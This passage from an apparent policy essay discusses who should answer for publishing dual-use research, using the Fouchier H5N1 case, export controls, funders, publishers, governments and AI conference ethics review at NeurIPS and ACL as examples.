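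Fouchier warned that the rule could require permits for hundreds of papers a year across the EU. He also noted that the list omitted H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had killed 43 people in China that year. In *COVID-19, SARS-CoV-2, and Export Controls*, Millett and Rutten (2020) found that lists of named pathogens still left unnecessary doubt about whether controls applied to the new coronavirus.

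A Dutch virologist may need a licence to publish a result, but American researchers can face the opposite problem. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, information that they don't publish openly becomes subject to US export control, and they may need a licence even to discuss it with foreign colleagues.

Enemark objects that the Dutch government had to choose between full publication and censorship. He proposes a permit that would let the authors send the complete paper to a list of named recipients. The government would pay the direct costs and share the findings with every country in the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. This answers the complaint that nobody would take charge of distributing the H5N1 details. But sending a dangerous method to the governments of well over 100 countries undermines the aim of keeping it from spreading.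 Enemark also acknowledges that the permit would probably help the authors' careers less than ordinary publication.

A conference's ethics review may not warn authors about laws like this. ACL Rolling Review tells ethics reviewers to apply the ACL code of ethics instead of national laws, because authors come from many countries. This is fair to authors, but a paper could pass ethics review and still expose its authors to prosecution at home.

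### Should authors or their funders answer?

Van der Bruggen thinks scientists bear the main responsibility. They choose the experiment, understand it best and decide whether to submit the results. They are also the only people involved at every stage, from the first idea to the preprint.

The H5N1 case suggests that a general sense of responsibility isn't enough. Fouchier had sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity, adopted in 2007, and believed his research complied with it. Van der Bruggen defends the code as a way to make scientists think, but says it was never meant to settle whether a particular experiment was acceptable. He found no reference to the code in either court's judgment.

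It is fairer to hold authors responsible for a specific duty, such as giving a company 30 days' notice, because everyone can check whether they did it. Predicting what terrorists might do with a virus is much harder, and van der Bruggen doesn't expect scientists to manage it alone. He and his colleagues at the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences recommended a permanent, independent commission that scientists could consult at any stage of a project. The Dutch government refused in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The Academy regretted the decision, and van der Bruggen objected that both offices were part of the government and that dual use involves more than exports.

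Institutions and funders can act before there is anything to publish. The US National Institutes of Health agreed to fund Fouchier's project several years before the controversy, so it had an early chance to plan for a dangerous result. His laboratory had been through safety checks and an upgrade, and Van der Bruggen says nobody accused Fouchier of breaking the safety rules. But the funder's checks dealt with how to keep the virus inside the laboratory, and people hadn't realised how different the question of publishing the results would be.

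The *Statement on research with potential misuse risk* from UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, includes the sharing of certain biological data among its examples of risky research. In *Biological and biomedical research with potential misuse risk*, UKRI expects the organisations it funds to consider alternative approaches and share findings responsibly. If national rules differ, those organisations must follow the strictest. According to *Ethics Committees' Practices in Healthcare, Banking and Research*, Germany's main research funder and national academy of sciences set up a joint committee on security-relevant research, which helps universities put its recommendations into practice.

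Funders can also impose a serious penalty by cutting off money. Resnik reports that the National Institutes of Health ended its funding of EcoHealth Alliance, a US research organisation, in May 2024 over lax oversight and reporting. But he reports that the agency had earlier been unaware that some of its money was paying for coronavirus research in Wuhan. A funder can't properly answer for work it doesn't know about, or for an experiment someone else paid for. At an AI company, the funder, employer and owner of the technology are often the same organisation, so an early check by the funder isn't independent either.

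### Should publishers or governments answer?

A publisher makes the last decision before a paper joins the official record, and it can see the finished results. Springer says in *Dual Use Research of Concern* that it will decline a potentially dangerous paper unless the benefits outweigh any risks. An editor who applies that rule should be able to explain the benefits.

It would be unfair to hold the editor responsible for everything that follows a wrong decision, because the authors may already have posted the paper, and another journal may take it. WHO noted these alternative routes as a weakness after its 2025 meeting with publishers. Critics think that scientists and editors have a conflict of interest because they want to publish, while security experts may not understand the science well enough to judge it impartially. An editor can reasonably be held responsible for ignoring a clear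 warning or failing to seek advice, but not for the spread of a result that was already public.

The argument for governments is that they have access to secret intelligence, can enforce their decisions and are answerable to voters. They can also check papers after publication. Denmark's biosecurity authority does regular spot checks and screens publications, according to the National Academies. If it finds a company working on dual-use technology, it can require a licence or compulsory guidance, and violations can lead to fines or prison. These checks could catch work that the company should have declared, but they can't undo the spread of a paper that people have already read.

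But a government's decisions apply only within its borders, and it could use security as an excuse to suppress embarrassing research, just as a company could. The permit requirement shocked the Dutch scientists partly because they saw it as a kind of censorship. A government that wants this power should therefore have to give reasons that an independent court or commission can examine on their merits, which never happened in the Dutch case.

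Susan Ehrlich, a retired American appeals court judge, looked back on the affair in *H5N1* (2014) and found no consensus on how to oversee dual-use research. People now agree at least that everyone involved has some duty, according to *Ethical oversight in dual-use research of concern* (2026). WHO's *Q&A on governing dual-use research* calls it a "shared responsibility" of governments, scientists, institutions, funders, publishers and others.

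Several parties share responsibility, but this only helps if each has a definite task. If everyone is responsible for preventing misuse in general, each can assume somebody else has dealt with it. For the chatbot paper, the authors could be responsible for warning the companies, their employer for checking the paper before release, and the programme chairs for giving reasons if they overrule an ethics objection. A government could set the penalty for leaving out a warning that the law requires.

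### Advisers, volunteers and anonymity

*Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* describes how the NSABB advised the US health department in the H5N1 case. If publication had led to a disaster, the board could have said it only gave advice, and the Dutch minister could have said he followed the experts.

Conferences divide the work in a similar way and add anonymity. NeurIPS removes ethics reviewers' names before authors see the reviews, so a junior researcher can criticise a powerful colleague's paper without fear of revenge. This is sensible, but NeurIPS also keeps flags private, so outsiders can't see who recommended what or whether the committee took the advice. Organisers also change from year to year, so if the chatbot paper caused harm 18 months after publication, the new chairs might know nothing about the case.

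Making individual reviewers legally liable would probably cause more problems than it solved. Suppose a volunteer thinks a paper has a 1 per cent chance of enabling serious harm. She risks being sued if she recommends acceptance but risks nothing if she recommends refusal, because the loss then falls on the authors and on people who could have used the research. A cautious volunteer would recommend refusing every such paper, blocking 99 harmless papers for each dangerous one.

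Other reviewers would stop volunteering. NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers for 958 flagged papers in 2024. If a quarter of the reviewers had left, the rest would have had to read almost seven papers each to give every paper two reviews, though NeurIPS had promised a maximum of five. They would have had less time for each paper, so the threat of liability could have led to more misses as well as more false alarms.

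This is a good argument against suing volunteers, but not against making a conference explain its decisions. The organisation can take responsibility for the outcome while its reviewers stay anonymous. In its handbook, ACL already asks ethics chairs to write a one-page report after each conference for the executive and a public blog. Programme chairs could also record their reasons whenever they accept a paper over a serious ethical objection, and pass this record to their successors. This would have required three records at ACL in 2024.
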